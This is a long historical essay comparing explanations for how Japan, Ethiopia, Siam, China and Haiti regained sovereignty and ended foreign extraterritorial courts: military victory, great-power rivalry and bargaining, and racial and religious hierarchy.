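Tariff autonomy, which Japan regained in 1911, is the hardest gain to attribute to a military victory. The date followed from the twelve-year limit in Britain's 1894 treaty with Japan, which the two governments had agreed before Japan fought either China or Russia. Japan still had to negotiate replacements for the old treaties. According to a diplomatic document published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Washington agreed, after further requests from Japan, that its own 1894 treaty would lapse when the 1911 treaty took effect. The timetable did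 not depend on Japan's victories, though they may have made the other powers less inclined to argue.

### Ethiopia after Adwa

Ethiopia is a better test than Japan in one respect, because it defeated a European power without first building a European-style legal system. In 1889 Emperor Menelik II signed a treaty with Italy at Wuchale. The Italian text required him to conduct his foreign relations through Rome, while the Amharic text only allowed him to. Italy announced a protectorate based on its version, Menelik renounced the treaty, and the two countries went to war. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, his army routed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000 men. The Ethiopians had several times as many soldiers, many of them with modern rifles.

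Within months of Adwa, Italy signed the Treaty of Addis Ababa (October 1896), giving up the Wuchale treaty and recognizing Ethiopia's full independence. Britain and France sent missions in 1897 and negotiated borders with Menelik. Adwa clearly helped Ethiopia stay independent and gain acceptance as a treaty partner, since Italy had claimed the country as a protectorate until it lost the battle.

Legal equality did not follow. Lai notes that in 1905 Oppenheim counted Japan and Turkey as members of the family of nations but called the position of Abyssinia, the usual European name for Ethiopia, "doubtful". He said the same of China, Korea, Persia and Siam, arguing that their civilization did not yet equip them to understand and carry out international law in every respect. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy, negotiating without Menelik, promised to respect Ethiopia's integrity but also agreed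 on the interests each would protect there if order broke down.

In 1908, twelve years after Ethiopia beat a European army, Menelik signed a treaty that gave France jurisdiction over French citizens in Ethiopia until Ethiopian law came into line with Europe's. Other powers claimed the same right through most-favoured-nation clauses. This is strong evidence against the idea that victory won equality, because Ethiopia accepted the kind of foreign jurisdiction that Japan had ended in 1899, and the treaty made ending it depend on legal reform.

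Ethiopia joined the League of Nations on 28 September 1923. Its government had to accept international rules against slavery and on arms imports, supply information to the League's Council, and consider the Council's recommendations on how it met these obligations. Other new members, such as Albania and the Baltic states, gave undertakings about minorities. But Japan had entered as a founding member with a permanent seat on the Council, and the rules on arms affected the kind of strength that had saved Ethiopia at Adwa in 1896. The victory at Adwa had kept Ethiopia in a position to apply for membership, but after twenty-seven years it can hardly have been the main reason for admission.

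In September 1935, Italy argued to the League that Ethiopia had failed to keep its promises, especially on slavery, and did not deserve its membership. Italy invaded on 3 October. The League found that Italy had broken its Covenant and imposed economic sanctions, but these did not cover oil. Italian forces used aircraft and poison gas against an army that had little defence against either. They took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and Italy annexed the country. Ethiopia had more formal recognition in 1935 than in 1896, but this did not prevent the conquest because Ethiopia was much weaker relative to Italy than it had been in 1896.

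After Adwa, Ethiopia had the advantage of European rivalry as well as military strength. Britain, France and Italy all held colonies on its borders, and each had reason to keep the others from taking the whole country. The battle meant that Italy could expect heavy losses in any further attempt at conquest, but it cannot show how long Ethiopia would have stayed independent with only one European neighbour.

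### Victors still faced judges

Suzuki himself raises an objection to the military explanation. He argues that only a state's peers can confer prestige, so a government that wants it must be seen to follow their norms. Japan's behaviour after 1905 supports him. According to KNHG's *Empire Ascendant* (2020), a notice of Heere's book from the Dutch historical society, Japan presented its victory over Russia as a triumph of civilization over backwardness. It would have had little reason to do so if winning had been enough to earn prestige.

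Japan was still working on its reputation five years later, in 1910, when London hosted a large six-month Japan-British Exhibition. *Meiji Japan's ascent towards world power* covers Japan's attempts in this period to raise its international status by influencing journalists, academics and exhibition-goers. Japan had embassies in the major capitals and two victories behind it, but it evidently believed that foreign opinion could still hold it back.

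Western governments also rewarded some victories much less than others. The Ottoman Empire was on the winning side in the Crimean War but still had to accept foreign courts on its territory. Haiti drove out a French army in 1803, but France did not recognize it until 1825. By contrast, the powers gave up their courts in Turkey less than a year after it defeated Greece in 1922. The military explanation needs to account for this difference, which victory alone cannot explain.

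A defender of the military explanation can reply that force helps a state keep its status, even if it cannot confer that status. Lai argues that the new treaties of 1894 were not yet safe when Japan went to war. If Japan had lost, or had seriously violated international law, the Western powers might have insisted on keeping their courts. Nobody can test this, because Japan won, but British jurisdiction still had five years to run, which left Britain time to reconsider.

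Korea provides more direct support. Japan's 1876 treaty with Korea declared it an independent state with full sovereign rights, as Shahabuddin notes, which undermined China's claim to authority there. But Korea lacked an army that could defend this status. In the alliance of 1902, Britain acknowledged that Japan had a special political as well as commercial interest in Korea, and in 1910 Japan annexed it. The declaration of independence had mainly helped Japan push China aside. Ethiopia, defeated in 1936, also had legal status without the force to protect it.

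Even this narrower claim has exceptions. Siam never defeated a Western great power, and China repeatedly lost to such powers, yet both were still states when the last foreign courts on their soil closed. Their own armies cannot be the main reason stronger powers stopped short of annexing them.

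## The case for great-power rivalry and bargaining

In 1895 King Chulalongkorn of Siam wrote to his interior minister that a country surrounded by stronger powers had three ways to protect itself: negotiating settlements, keeping enough strength to maintain peace, and reforming its administration. He and his ministers knew that Siam was too weak to rely on arms. Numnonda, in *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations, 1900-1909*, describes how the king instead stayed friendly with Britain and France and used their rivalry where he could.

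Competition among strong states could help a weak one in three ways. Two rivals may both leave the country between them alone, because each prefers a weak neighbour to a border with the other. They may bid against each other for its favour. A power at war may make concessions to an ally it needs.

These mechanisms explain different outcomes. A buffer state may survive because neither rival will let the other take it, but that gives neither rival a reason to close its consular courts there. Bidding and wartime need do, because a great power can give up its legal privileges in exchange for the state's support.

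### Organized hypocrisy

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner supplies the theory behind this explanation. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) argues that in relations between states a "logic of consequences", based on power and interest, usually prevails over a "logic of appropriateness", based on norms and principles. Rulers break the rule that states are independent and equal when that serves their interests, while still endorsing it, which Krasner calls organized hypocrisy. Hymans compares the sovereignty norm, as Krasner describes it, to ready-made guidelines that save governments effort in routine cases and that they can easily alter when their interests require it.

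Krasner also distinguishes kinds of sovereignty that people tend to treat as one. International legal sovereignty is mutual recognition, including the capacity to make treaties. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's territory. A state can have either without the other. Siam had enough international legal sovereignty to sign a treaty with Britain in 1855, but it gave up some of its Vattelian sovereignty by signing.

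Rulers may compromise their sovereignty by contract, where each side expects to gain and acts only if the other does, or under coercion, where a stronger state's threats leave the weaker one worse off. The 1855 treaty between Britain and Siam had the form of a contract. But before the British envoy, Sir John Bowring, arrived in Bangkok, the Siamese government learned that many British warships were in the China Sea, that he would bring only a few, and that he disliked the idea of using force.

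In *Organized Hypocrisy in nineteenth-century East Asia*, Krasner applies the theory to the region. Western states imposed treaty ports in violation of their own principle of non-intervention, and Japan chose whichever principles suited its material interests. Korea fits the theory less well. Krasner says its educated elite, whose position was tied to Confucian principles, failed to pursue policies that might have kept the country independent. If interests usually prevail, we need to know why they did not in Korea. Krasner could answer that Confucian principles served the elite's interests at home, but if we can choose so freely whose interests count, the theory could fit almost any outcome.

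The rivalry explanation is easier to test because it specifies in advance which interest mattered. If competition won concessions, they should have come when powers were competing for a country's favour and stopped when the powers cooperated.

### Siam between Britain and France

By the 1890s Britain held Burma to the west of Siam and much of the Malay Peninsula to the south, while France held Vietnam and Cambodia to the east. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. After a blockade, Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong, which covered most of present-day Laos. The rivalry between Britain and France did not prevent this loss, and Britain advised the Siamese to accept the French terms.

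In January 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river basin without the other's consent. Numnonda says this did not reassure the Siamese, since they had taken no part in it. The agreement also left the outer provinces exposed. Suthiwartnarueput's *From Extraterritoriality to Equality* reproduces a 1902 American map that labels the land on either side of the centre as French and British spheres. In 1897 Britain added a secret convention, under which Siam needed British approval to grant prospecting licences in the Malay Peninsula.

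The buffer explanation is strongest for the 1896 agreement between Britain and France. Siam's army could not have kept France out of Bangkok that year, and its legal codes would not be complete for almost forty years. Britain wanted to keep France away from Burma and Malaya, and France wanted to avoid a war with Britain. Those interests explain the agreement better than any institution the Siamese had built.

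The same rivalry made extraterritoriality worse. As Britain and France annexed Siam's neighbours, people from those places who lived in Siam became British or French subjects, some of them after generations in the country. Numnonda puts the number of Britain's Asian subjects there at about 10,000 in 1892, and of French subjects at about 6,000 in the 1890s. The British and French legations commonly took their subjects' side. In 1904 the French consul demanded the release of Ploy, whom the local authorities had arrested for injuring someone. Ploy held a certificate as a French Cambodian subject. Although investigators found that he and his father were both Siamese and had served in the navy for more than ten years, the government handed him over.

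### Buying back jurisdiction

Siam opened talks with Britain in 1902 about ending extraterritoriality. The talks stalled in 1905 and resumed only when the two governments began discussing a railway down the Malay Peninsula in 1906. Numnonda thinks Siam's efforts would have achieved little without the railway, because it offered Britain benefits that better Siamese courts did not.

France made the next concession in 1907, when it agreed to place all its Asian subjects in Siam under Siamese courts. Siam ceded the Cambodian provinces of Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon and received some smaller territories in return. This agreement helped advance Siam's talks with Britain. Under a treaty of 10 March 1909, Siam transferred its rights over four Malay states, Kedah, Kelantan, Trengganu and Perlis, to Britain. Britain gave up jurisdiction over its subjects in Siam, cancelled the secret convention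 and lent Siam £4 million at 4 per cent interest to build the railway.

This was a contract in Krasner's sense, since each side gave something up to get something it wanted more. It is hard to say how good a bargain Siam made. Siam had to repay the loan, and Britain gave up less jurisdiction than Numnonda's summary suggests. Koompirochana calls the 1909 treaty an important turning point, but only the treaties of 1925 set a definite time for Siam to regain full jurisdiction over all British subjects.

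Britain and France made their largest concessions to Siam before the First World War after settling their main colonial quarrels in April 1904, so the dates do not fit a simple story of rivals bidding against each other. In the 1904 settlement they also disclaimed any intention of annexing Siamese territory, yet within five years each had acquired some by treaty, which is a very strong example for Krasner's argument. Competition may still have mattered in a weaker form, since Britain would have found it awkward to keep a privilege that France had given up, but Siam bargained mainly with land in these years.

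The best evidence of bidding comes from Washington. Oblas's *Treaty Revision and the Role of the American Foreign Affairs Adviser 1909-1925* describes a 1909 meeting at which Ransford Miller, head of the State Department's Far Eastern bureau, said that Siam must complete its legal codes before the United States gave up jurisdiction. Japan had accepted that rule in 1894, and China and Korea would ask for whatever Siam received. Miller then asked whether Siam wanted anything else, and offered a new commercial treaty. In June 1910 the American minister in Bangkok reported that Washington did not intend to be outdone by any other nation and wanted "to go Siam one better".

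Siam rejected the first American offer. The competitive spirit also applied more to tariffs than to courts. The United States had little to lose, too. According to the same minister, missionaries were almost the only private Americans who cared about the negotiations.

In 1920 the United States signed a treaty giving up its consular courts and its limits on Siam's tariffs. It kept the right to remove cases from Siamese courts until five years after Siam's legal codes were in force, and Siam would gain tariff freedom only if the other powers also agreed to it without compensation. Koompirochana considers this treaty vital to Siam's negotiations with Britain. Siam had already joined the Allies in the First World War, which Suthiwartnarueput thinks may also have helped. The peace treaties ended the privileges of Germany, Austria and Hungary in Siam.

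France and Britain followed in 1925, without taking more land. France nearly delayed its treaty because of an assault on a Frenchwoman in Ratchaburi. It signed only after reserving the right to reopen negotiations for judicial safeguards if the trial gave it reason to. French officials evidently did care how Siamese courts would perform, or at least how French voters would react if the courts performed badly.

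British officials seem to have known less. Francis Sayre, the American who negotiated for Siam, complained of the Foreign Office's "entire ignorance of the real Siamese situation". Yet within about two weeks of his first interview with the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, he had obtained Britain's agreement to negotiate. Neither fear of a rival nor close study of Siamese courts explains such a quick decision. Britain had much less at stake than in 1909, and its main competitors had already given way.

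Siam completed its codes in 1935 and then negotiated a last set of equal treaties. In 1937 Britain became the first power to give up its remaining rights.

### The king, the codes and the price

Numnonda accepts that Anglo-French jealousy helped keep Siam independent, but doubts that it could have done so without Chulalongkorn. The king did have choices. He could have refused to cede anything, as some of his subjects would have preferred, or relied so heavily on one power that the other became alarmed.

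Burma's last king made the mistake of alarming the British by dealing with France in the early 1880s, and they annexed what remained of his kingdom after a short war in 1885. King Chulalongkorn of Siam faced the same two powers and kept his country independent, which is some evidence that skill mattered. But Burma had already lost two wars to Britain and bordered British India, so the two cases are not fully comparable.

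Legal reform is a stronger explanation for the final stage. The American rule of 1909 made completed codes a condition of full jurisdiction, the 1920 treaty kept a version of it, and Britain gave up its last rights two years after Siam met the condition. Suthiwartnarueput dates the end of all the foreign privileges to 1939. But reform cannot explain why Siam was still independent and able to carry it out. It also does not explain the concessions of 1907 and 1909, which Siam obtained by ceding territory when its codes were far from finished.

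Suthiwartnarueput says the cessions are believed to have contributed to Siam's independence. They gained time, and Siam gave up outlying dependencies rather than its centre. Its hold over the Malay states was so loose that its talks with Britain covered their exact status. Siam therefore regained jurisdiction over foreigners partly by giving up authority over other peoples, who had no say in the exchange. A state without such dependencies would have had less to offer.

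### China in 1943

China is the clearest case of a concession to a wartime ally, although Kayaoglu (2010), in *American Legal Imperialism*, attributes the concession mainly to the Nationalist government's legal reforms of the 1930s and a change in American opinion.

Some of the timing supports him. In the summer of 1931 British and Chinese negotiators had a draft that would have phased out British jurisdiction over about ten years, and the Nationalists had by then enacted much of a modern legal code. The talks lapsed after Japan invaded Manchuria that September. Britain was therefore willing in principle to give up its jurisdiction before it needed China as an ally. But most of the decade's reforms came too late to have influenced Britain's position in 1931.

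By 1942 the Nationalist government could not show how well its courts worked. Japan had driven it inland to Chungking, and Chan's *The Abrogation of British Extraterritoriality in China 1942–43* (1977) describes it as controlling only the south-west corner of the country. In a memorandum of March 1942, Walter A. Adams of the State Department pointed out that Japanese forces held the part of China that contained most American investment and, in normal times, most of the American residents and trade. The United States was considering whether to give up its jurisdiction over Americans in China at a time when it could no longer run its courts there and China could not yet try those citizens itself.

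American officials had reasons to wait. One, listed in a memorandum by Hamilton, head of the State Department's Far Eastern division, was that Washington had recently promised China to move quickly once peace returned. Britain was even less eager. According to a note from the US Secretary of State to the British ambassador, the British government said in April 1942 that the moment was unfavourable but that it would respond sympathetically if China raised the matter.

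Washington changed its mind first and proposed a joint approach to China at the start of September. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, agreed, although he called the time "not altogether opportune" in his reply, according to the State Department's records. On 22 October Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote in his diary that the Americans "really have bounced us over this". Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, told Churchill the same day that people there felt Britain had done the right thing only because of the Americans.

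These papers give a good idea of Britain's motives in 1942. Its standing in China had collapsed with the fall of Hong Kong in December 1941, and Chan cites a British ambassador's account of Chinese "bewilderment" and "disillusionment" at the defeat. If Britain had kept its courts in China while the United States gave up its own, it would have offended China and embarrassed the United States, both of them allies.

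On 11 January 1943, the United States and Britain signed treaties with China giving up their extraterritorial rights there. The American treaty refers to the United States and China as "equal and sovereign States". Two days earlier, Japan had agreed to give up its own extraterritorial rights in a deal with the Chinese government it sponsored in Nanking, so both sides in the war were now offering to end a privilege they had long held in China.

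China's leverage as an ally had limits. China also wanted Britain to return the New Territories, the leased land that makes up most of Hong Kong. The British cabinet refused in late December 1942, and China signed the treaty without them. Britain gave up rights it could not then use and probably could not have restored after the war, but it kept its claim to land it hoped to recover.

Alliance seems to have helped a weak state most while the war was still going on. China after the First World War and the Ottoman Empire after the Crimean War had also been victorious allies, but neither got rid of its foreign courts. In both cases their stronger allies refused after the fighting had ended, when they no longer needed help. In 1942, by contrast, the United States still wanted China to keep Japanese armies occupied.

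### Buffers were more likely to die

In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal looked at buffer states that disappeared as well as those that lasted, and found that buffers were significantly more likely to die than other states. Siam's survival therefore does not show that a buffer's position was generally safe.

Her explanation assumes the same preferences as the buffer theory. Each rival would accept an independent state between them, but fears that the other will seize it and gain a strategic advantage. Neither can credibly promise to hold back, so each has a reason to seize the state first. A state with only one powerful neighbour is not subject to this competition.

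Fazal used event-history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how the risk of an event in a given period varies with a subject's characteristics. State death meant the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on the article, gives the main figures:

- **Sample:** 202 states since 1816, with at least 500,000 people and either diplomatic recognition or membership of the League of Nations or United Nations. Fifty of them died, 35 violently.
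- **Buffers:** states lying between two long-term rivals, unless an ocean separated the rivals.
- **Risk:** at any given time, a buffer was about 2.4 times as likely as another state to die violently, and about 3.1 times as likely to die by any means.
- **Other factors:** power and alliances made little measurable difference to violent death, and violent death almost ceased after 1945.

The study also covers Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves in 1772, 1793 and 1795. The Poles tried both internal reform and alliances, but neither saved them. The partitions are a serious problem for the claim that rivalry generally helps states survive. The study's weak result for power is almost as serious a problem for the military explanation.

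The sample limits what we can infer from the result about non-Western states. Fazal counted only states that already had diplomatic recognition or belonged to an international organization, so the data omit many Asian and African kingdoms, and their conquest did not count as a state death. According to the notes, the coding may also miss buffers between colonies. Siam lay between British and French colonies, far from Britain and France themselves.

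Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) partly addresses this problem by adding "territorial contenders", which control land and people but lack formal diplomatic recognition. Somaliland is a present-day example. The book's data go back to 1810. Political Violence at Glance's *Territorial Contenders* (2019) describes an earlier version of the data, with 1,942 yearly observations of variables such as troop numbers, alliances and outside military support.

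Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* reports strong support for the claim that buffer states are especially likely to die. Buffers also lost more wars, which helps explain why. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, had drawn attention to territorial paths to state death. Lemke tested whether disputes over land both make a state a buffer and lead to its death, and found no support for this. Across the wider population of states, he also found no relationship between a state's strength and its death.

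Lemke's definition of death is unusually broad. Gleditsch, a political scientist who discusses the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that Lemke includes cases where a territorial contender replaces a government, which others might call a change of regime. Gleditsch also thinks the findings fit the English School's idea of a rule-based international society better than they fit realism, the view that power and security drive what states do. If he is right, the findings count against Krasner's emphasis on interest as well as against the protective version of the buffer theory.

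Two studies with different populations both found that it was dangerous for a state to be located between rivals. Neither shows that rivalry endangered every buffer state, and neither measures bidding or wartime concessions.

### The powers held together

The other major objection is that the Western powers could act together over foreign courts. *Directory and Chronicle 1940*, a commercial handbook for East Asia, reports that they unanimously adopted their resolution on extraterritoriality in China at Washington in 1921. If they were competing for China's goodwill, one of them should have refused to join the others.

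Under the most-favoured-nation clause, a power that closed its courts in return for a trading privilege might have had to share that privilege with the rest, as Japan's 1888 treaty with Mexico showed. A weak state therefore could not easily reward the first power to help it, and the powers had good reason to negotiate as a group.

The rivalry explanation roughly predicts the refusal of 1921, since the powers cooperated and kept their courts. Lausanne in 1923 is much harder to explain this way, because the Western states gave up their courts there in a single treaty. Kayaoglu describes this as a bargain over Turkey's legal reforms.

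The Ottoman Empire before 1914 presents the opposite difficulty. Few countries attracted more great-power rivalry, yet *The Ottoman Empire's Elusive Dream of Sovereignty* (Kayaoglu 2010) reports that from 1856 until 1914 Western states kept refusing the empire's requests to end extraterritoriality. Their disputes over Ottoman territory did not stop them from agreeing that Ottoman judges should not try Europeans.

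A defender of the rivalry explanation can point to cases where one power acted alone, as Britain did with Japan in 1894 and the United States did with Siam in 1920. Pressure could also come from outside the group, as in 1942, when Britain and the United States acted together over China while fighting Japan. Still, these joint decisions suggest that competition among the Western powers was not usually what ended foreign courts, though they don't rule out exceptions.

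### When rivals hold back

Fazal's later book, *State Death* (2007), allows that some buffer states survive when something limits their neighbours' resources or incentives to take them. Siam fits this description. Britain and France's 1896 agreement to limit their rivalry protected Siam's core more than the rivalry itself did. Both powers had larger concerns elsewhere, and each could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because neither could march an army to Bangkok unnoticed. Each could also take land at Siam's edges without destroying the state.

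An agreement between rivals could also end a country's independence. In April 1904, Britain and France reaffirmed their arrangement over Siam. In the same settlement, France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. Egypt and Morocco had both become protectorates by the end of 1914. In Korea, the danger came from one rival's outright victory. After Japan defeated China and Russia, no nearby power was both willing and able to stop it.

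A buffer state was therefore safest when its neighbours were too evenly matched for either to win easily, preferred having it between them to sharing a border, and could trust each other to leave it in place. It was in danger if one neighbour expected the other to move against it first, or if they found a way to divide it that suited both. The buffer state had only limited influence over these conditions.

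A buffer state could survive and still be far from equal. Neither British India nor the Russian Empire absorbed Afghanistan, which lay between them, but Britain controlled its foreign relations until 1919. British jurisdiction in Siam ended forty-one years after the agreement that protected the country's centre.

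## The case for racial and religious hierarchy

Some scholars give more weight to the Western powers' agreement to keep Europeans out of Ottoman courts than to their competition for Ottoman territory. These scholars think Western governments ranked peoples by race and religion, and that this ranking limited how much recognition a non-Western state could gain through better courts, a stronger army or skilful diplomacy.

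The broader version of this argument is that European jurists developed the idea of sovereignty while justifying colonial rule, so it excluded non-Europeans from the start. The narrower version is that officials applied the same tests for recognition more harshly to people who were not white or not Christian. Historians can check the narrower version by comparing how a government treated different applicants. The broader version could be true even if every official was even-handed, because tests designed to exclude non-Europeans would do so even when applied fairly.

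### Sovereignty and the colonial encounter

In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, the legal scholar Anghie argues that jurists improvised the doctrine of sovereignty as they tried to account for relations between Europeans and the peoples they colonized. He rejects the usual history, in which European states worked out sovereignty among themselves and then gradually extended it to everyone else. His earliest example is the sixteenth-century Spanish jurist Francisco de Vitoria, who described the peoples of the Americas as primitive and lacking full legal personality, and then used natural law to justify Spanish intervention to civilize them.

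Anghie uses the term "dynamic of difference" for the recurring pattern in which jurists describe one culture as universal and civilized and another as particular and uncivilized, and then devise ways of closing the gap. Each time a society closes one gap, the jurists find another, so the society never fully counts as civilized. In *Finding the peripheries* (2012), Anghie adds that a single body of international law came to cover all states only at the end of the nineteenth century, mainly because European empires had conquered so much of the world.

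*A conceptual history of recognition in British international legal thought* gives some reason to doubt that exclusion came first. It traces early problems of recognition to disputes within Europe, such as the Dutch declaration of independence from Spain in 1581. The first British textbooks to discuss recognition, from the 1850s on, dealt almost entirely with European states and European-style colonies in the Americas. Between 1873 and 1885, the Scottish jurist James Lorimer made Christianity and civilization part of the concept to resist growing pressure to recognize the Ottoman Empire, Japan and China.

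For recognition in particular, the religious and cultural tests look more like a later addition than the original purpose. But Lorimer added them just as non-European states were getting closer to admission, as Anghie's dynamic would lead us to expect.

In *Boundaries of the International*, Pitts (2018) studies how British and French writers used the law of nations in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Pitts calls their outlook a "parochial universalism" because they treated Europe's local rules as binding on everyone, which made Europe the judge of its own disputes. In a typical minor quarrel in 1844, Chinese officials asked Caleb Cushing, who had come to negotiate a treaty for the United States, not to have his ships fire a twenty-one-gun salute, because it was not a Chinese custom and might frighten people. Cushing was outraged. He insisted on the courtesies usual among Western nations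 and predicted trouble for China if it kept refusing them.

Pitts argues that Europeans used two incompatible arguments to deny non-Western states equal treatment. Some held that European law bound every state and that China and the Ottoman Empire were lawless exceptions. Others held that the law belonged to Christendom alone. But Pitts also finds that critics of empire drew on the law of nations, so it was never only a tool for exclusion.

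In *The Ottoman Empire, the Origins of Extraterritoriality, and International Legal Theory*, Özsu argues that jurists developed the category of "semi-civilized" states, ranked between "savage" peoples and "civilized" states, partly through dealing with the Ottomans over consular courts. They then placed China, Japan and several other countries in it. These states had institutions strong enough to resist formal colonization, which gave them more influence over international law. In Özsu's account, the Ottoman government deliberately presented itself differently to different audiences. Rank therefore affected what a state could attempt as well as how others treated it.

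### Haiti and the price of recognition

Haiti is a difficult case for the view that victory, Christianity or European-style institutions secured recognition, because it had all three. Its people, most of whom had been enslaved, defeated the French army in 1803 and declared independence on 1 January 1804. Its governments published constitutions and legal codes, and it was the first of the new American states to make Catholicism its official religion. Yet France withheld recognition until 1825, and the United States until 1862.

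The delay in recognizing Haiti was partly legal. Britain had conceded American independence by treaty in 1783, but France signed nothing similar in 1804. Gaffield (2015) explains in *A New Look at Haiti's Struggle for International Recognition* that other governments had to choose between Haiti's actual independence and France's continuing claim. War also mattered. Britain had helped the Haitian forces against France in late 1803, even though white planters in its own Caribbean colonies feared that the revolution would spread. Gaffield still thinks the debate over Haiti had a racial dimension that was missing from the debates over the United States and Latin America, because most Haitians were not white and had been slaves.

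The Latin American republics are a good comparison for Haiti, since Spain also refused for years to give up its claims. The United States recognized Mexico and Colombia in 1822 and Britain followed in 1825, although Spain did not recognize Mexico until 1836. Britain waited until France had given way before it recognized Haiti. Caribbean National Weekly's *France formally recognizes Haiti's independence* dates British recognition to May 1826. France's claim cannot explain why the United States waited another thirty-six years.

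French policy had a commercial motive. Lewis (2022), in *A Commercial (Neo)Colony?*, shows that merchants, rather than the former planters, pushed France towards recognising Haiti. Haiti did not admit French ships, so they traded there under false flags, while British merchants paid reduced duties. In 1820 France's commercial council set out terms that became the royal ordinance of 17 April 1825. The ordinance halved Haitian customs duties for French ships and demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists. In July a French envoy, backed by fourteen warships, presented it to President Jean-Pierre Boyer as non-negotiable.

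Lewis sees the indemnity as a concession to the planters, made so that the merchants could have their trade. According to Brière, a historian of Franco-Haitian relations, the idea first came from Haiti's president, Alexandre Pétion, who suggested compensation in 1814 to weaken the planters' campaign for reconquest. *Haiti's independence debt*, published by the French national library (BnF), puts the final sum at 15 per cent of the French state's annual revenue and at least ten times Haiti's annual revenue. France later reduced the debt to 90 million francs, which Haiti still could not afford. *France says it was unjust to Haiti* (Nouvian and Corbet, 2025) reports that President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged in April 2025 that this had been an injustice and announced a joint commission of historians.

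Like Haiti, Brazil agreed to pay for recognition, promising Portugal two million pounds in the same year. But Haiti's payment compensated slaveholders, at least indirectly, for the loss of people who had freed themselves. France wanted an agreement in the 1820s because of trade, and racial slavery helps explain what it thought it could charge.

Race is much easier to see in the American debate. Matthewson's *United States Recognition* recounts how Southern states blocked recognition of Haiti in Congress for decades. Recognition passed only in 1862, after those states had seceded. By then the membership of Congress had changed, but Haiti's courts and army had not suddenly improved.

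The remaining opponents were open about their reasons. Senator Garrett Davis of Kentucky wanted to send only consuls. If Haiti sent a diplomat of full rank, he argued, the president would have to receive a Black man and his family on the same terms as white diplomats. The Senate rejected his amendment and passed the bill 32 to 7, according to Voteview's *37th Congress > Senate > Vote 269*. In the House, Biddle called the measure part of a dangerous policy of emancipation (*Speech of Hon. Charles J. Biddle, of Pennsylvania*). He said the strength of a party "bent on making new Haytis" was reason enough not to recognize the old one.

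Senator Charles Sumner, who sponsored the bill, avoided the subject of race and based his argument on trade. He pointed out that the United States already kept diplomats in eighteen countries that traded less with it than Haiti did, including Hawai'i, which had about 70,000 people. Hawaiians were not white either, so the American objection was to a Black state founded by a slave revolt rather than to every non-white state.

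### A Catholic state without a concordat

Haitian leaders also sought recognition from the Pope. In *A conversation with Davis Prize recipient Julia Gaffield*, an interview with Byers, Gaffield explains that European governments in 1804 still saw the family of nations mainly as a community of Christian states, so an official relationship with Rome would have helped to show that Haiti belonged. She argues that the family of nations became primarily a community of white nations over the nineteenth century.

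Haiti and the Holy See negotiated for decades before signing a concordat, a treaty governing the Church's position in Haiti, on 28 March 1860. Barcia (2020), reviewing Gaffield's research in *From Revolution to Recognition*, notes that papal envoys to Haiti regularly used racist language. One of them, Bishop John England, hoped to uplift "the African race" and considered Africans barbarians. Rome was also slow to recognize the Latin American republics, but Barcia finds little evidence of the same language there.

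The Church was only partly responsible for the delay. Gaffield says that Haitian leaders also held back because they did not want an outside power to control institutions in their country. The envoys' language is good evidence of prejudice, but it does not show how many years of the delay prejudice caused.

In *The Racialization of International Law after the Haitian Revolution* (2020), Gaffield goes further and argues that racial ideas became more explicit in international law as Haiti built up its claim to be a civilized state. A dispute with Britain in the late 1830s seems to fit this argument. According to Barcia, Britain pressed Haiti to sign a treaty against the slave trade and questioned whether it was civilized when it hesitated, although Haiti had abolished slavery decades earlier and its privateers had captured at least four slave ships between 1811 and 1820. But Britain wanted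 similar treaties from almost every Atlantic state, so Haiti's treatment was unusual more for how Britain talked about its reluctance than for the demand itself.

### Japan's proposal at Paris in 1919

Japan came to the Paris Peace Conference in 1919 as one of the victors of the First World War and was about to take a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council. It already had equal treaties, an empire and a strong navy, so it would have had little left to ask for if rank depended only on power and law.

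Japan's government still expected racial prejudice to put the country at a disadvantage. In *The League of Nations and the principle of racial equality*, Hatcho quotes instructions for the delegates to seek safeguards against this prejudice, because Japan could not risk staying outside the League. The delegates raised the idea with the American secretary of state, Robert Lansing, on 26 January and with President Woodrow Wilson's adviser Edward House a week later. Both men were sympathetic.

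In its first formal proposal, in February, Japan asked League members not to discriminate against foreigners by race or nationality. After that failed, its delegates offered a milder text for the preamble of the League's Covenant. It endorsed the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals, but did not mention race.

The historian Naoko Shimazu argues that Japan originally wanted a way to resolve disputes over Japanese immigration to the United States and the British Dominions, not equality for all races, and that it saw race as closely connected to its status as a great power. The Daily Star's *Racists do stupid things that ruin the world* agrees that Japan was mainly seeking assurance for itself, and points out that Japan discriminated against Chinese people at home. These motives do not weaken the case as evidence, because a government that wanted equality only for its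 own people would have had every reason to drop the matter if its great-power status had already secured that equality.

The commission drafting the Covenant voted on the proposal on 11 April 1919, and 11 of the 17 delegates present supported it. Some newspapers at the time reported six votes against, but The Daily Star says the other six delegates did not vote against it. Wilson, who chaired the meeting, ruled that the proposal had failed because the vote was not unanimous. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, he had let other matters pass without unanimity.

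According to *Documentary History*, a record of how the Covenant was drafted, the opponents feared that the clause would cause serious controversy and lead to interference in states' domestic affairs. They also said that a permanent Council seat already made Japan fully equal to the other great powers. Wilson argued that the Covenant recognized the equality of states and that the amendment would cause trouble outside the commission.

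Much of this trouble concerned immigration. Australia had restricted non-white immigration since 1901, and its prime minister, William Hughes, pushed the rest of the British delegation to oppose the clause. Purcell, in *Paris Peace Discord*, blames the British Empire delegation for effectively blocking it. Shimazu explains that Britain feared the clause would let non-white people immigrate freely to the Dominions, and that Wilson was willing to sacrifice almost anything to create the League.

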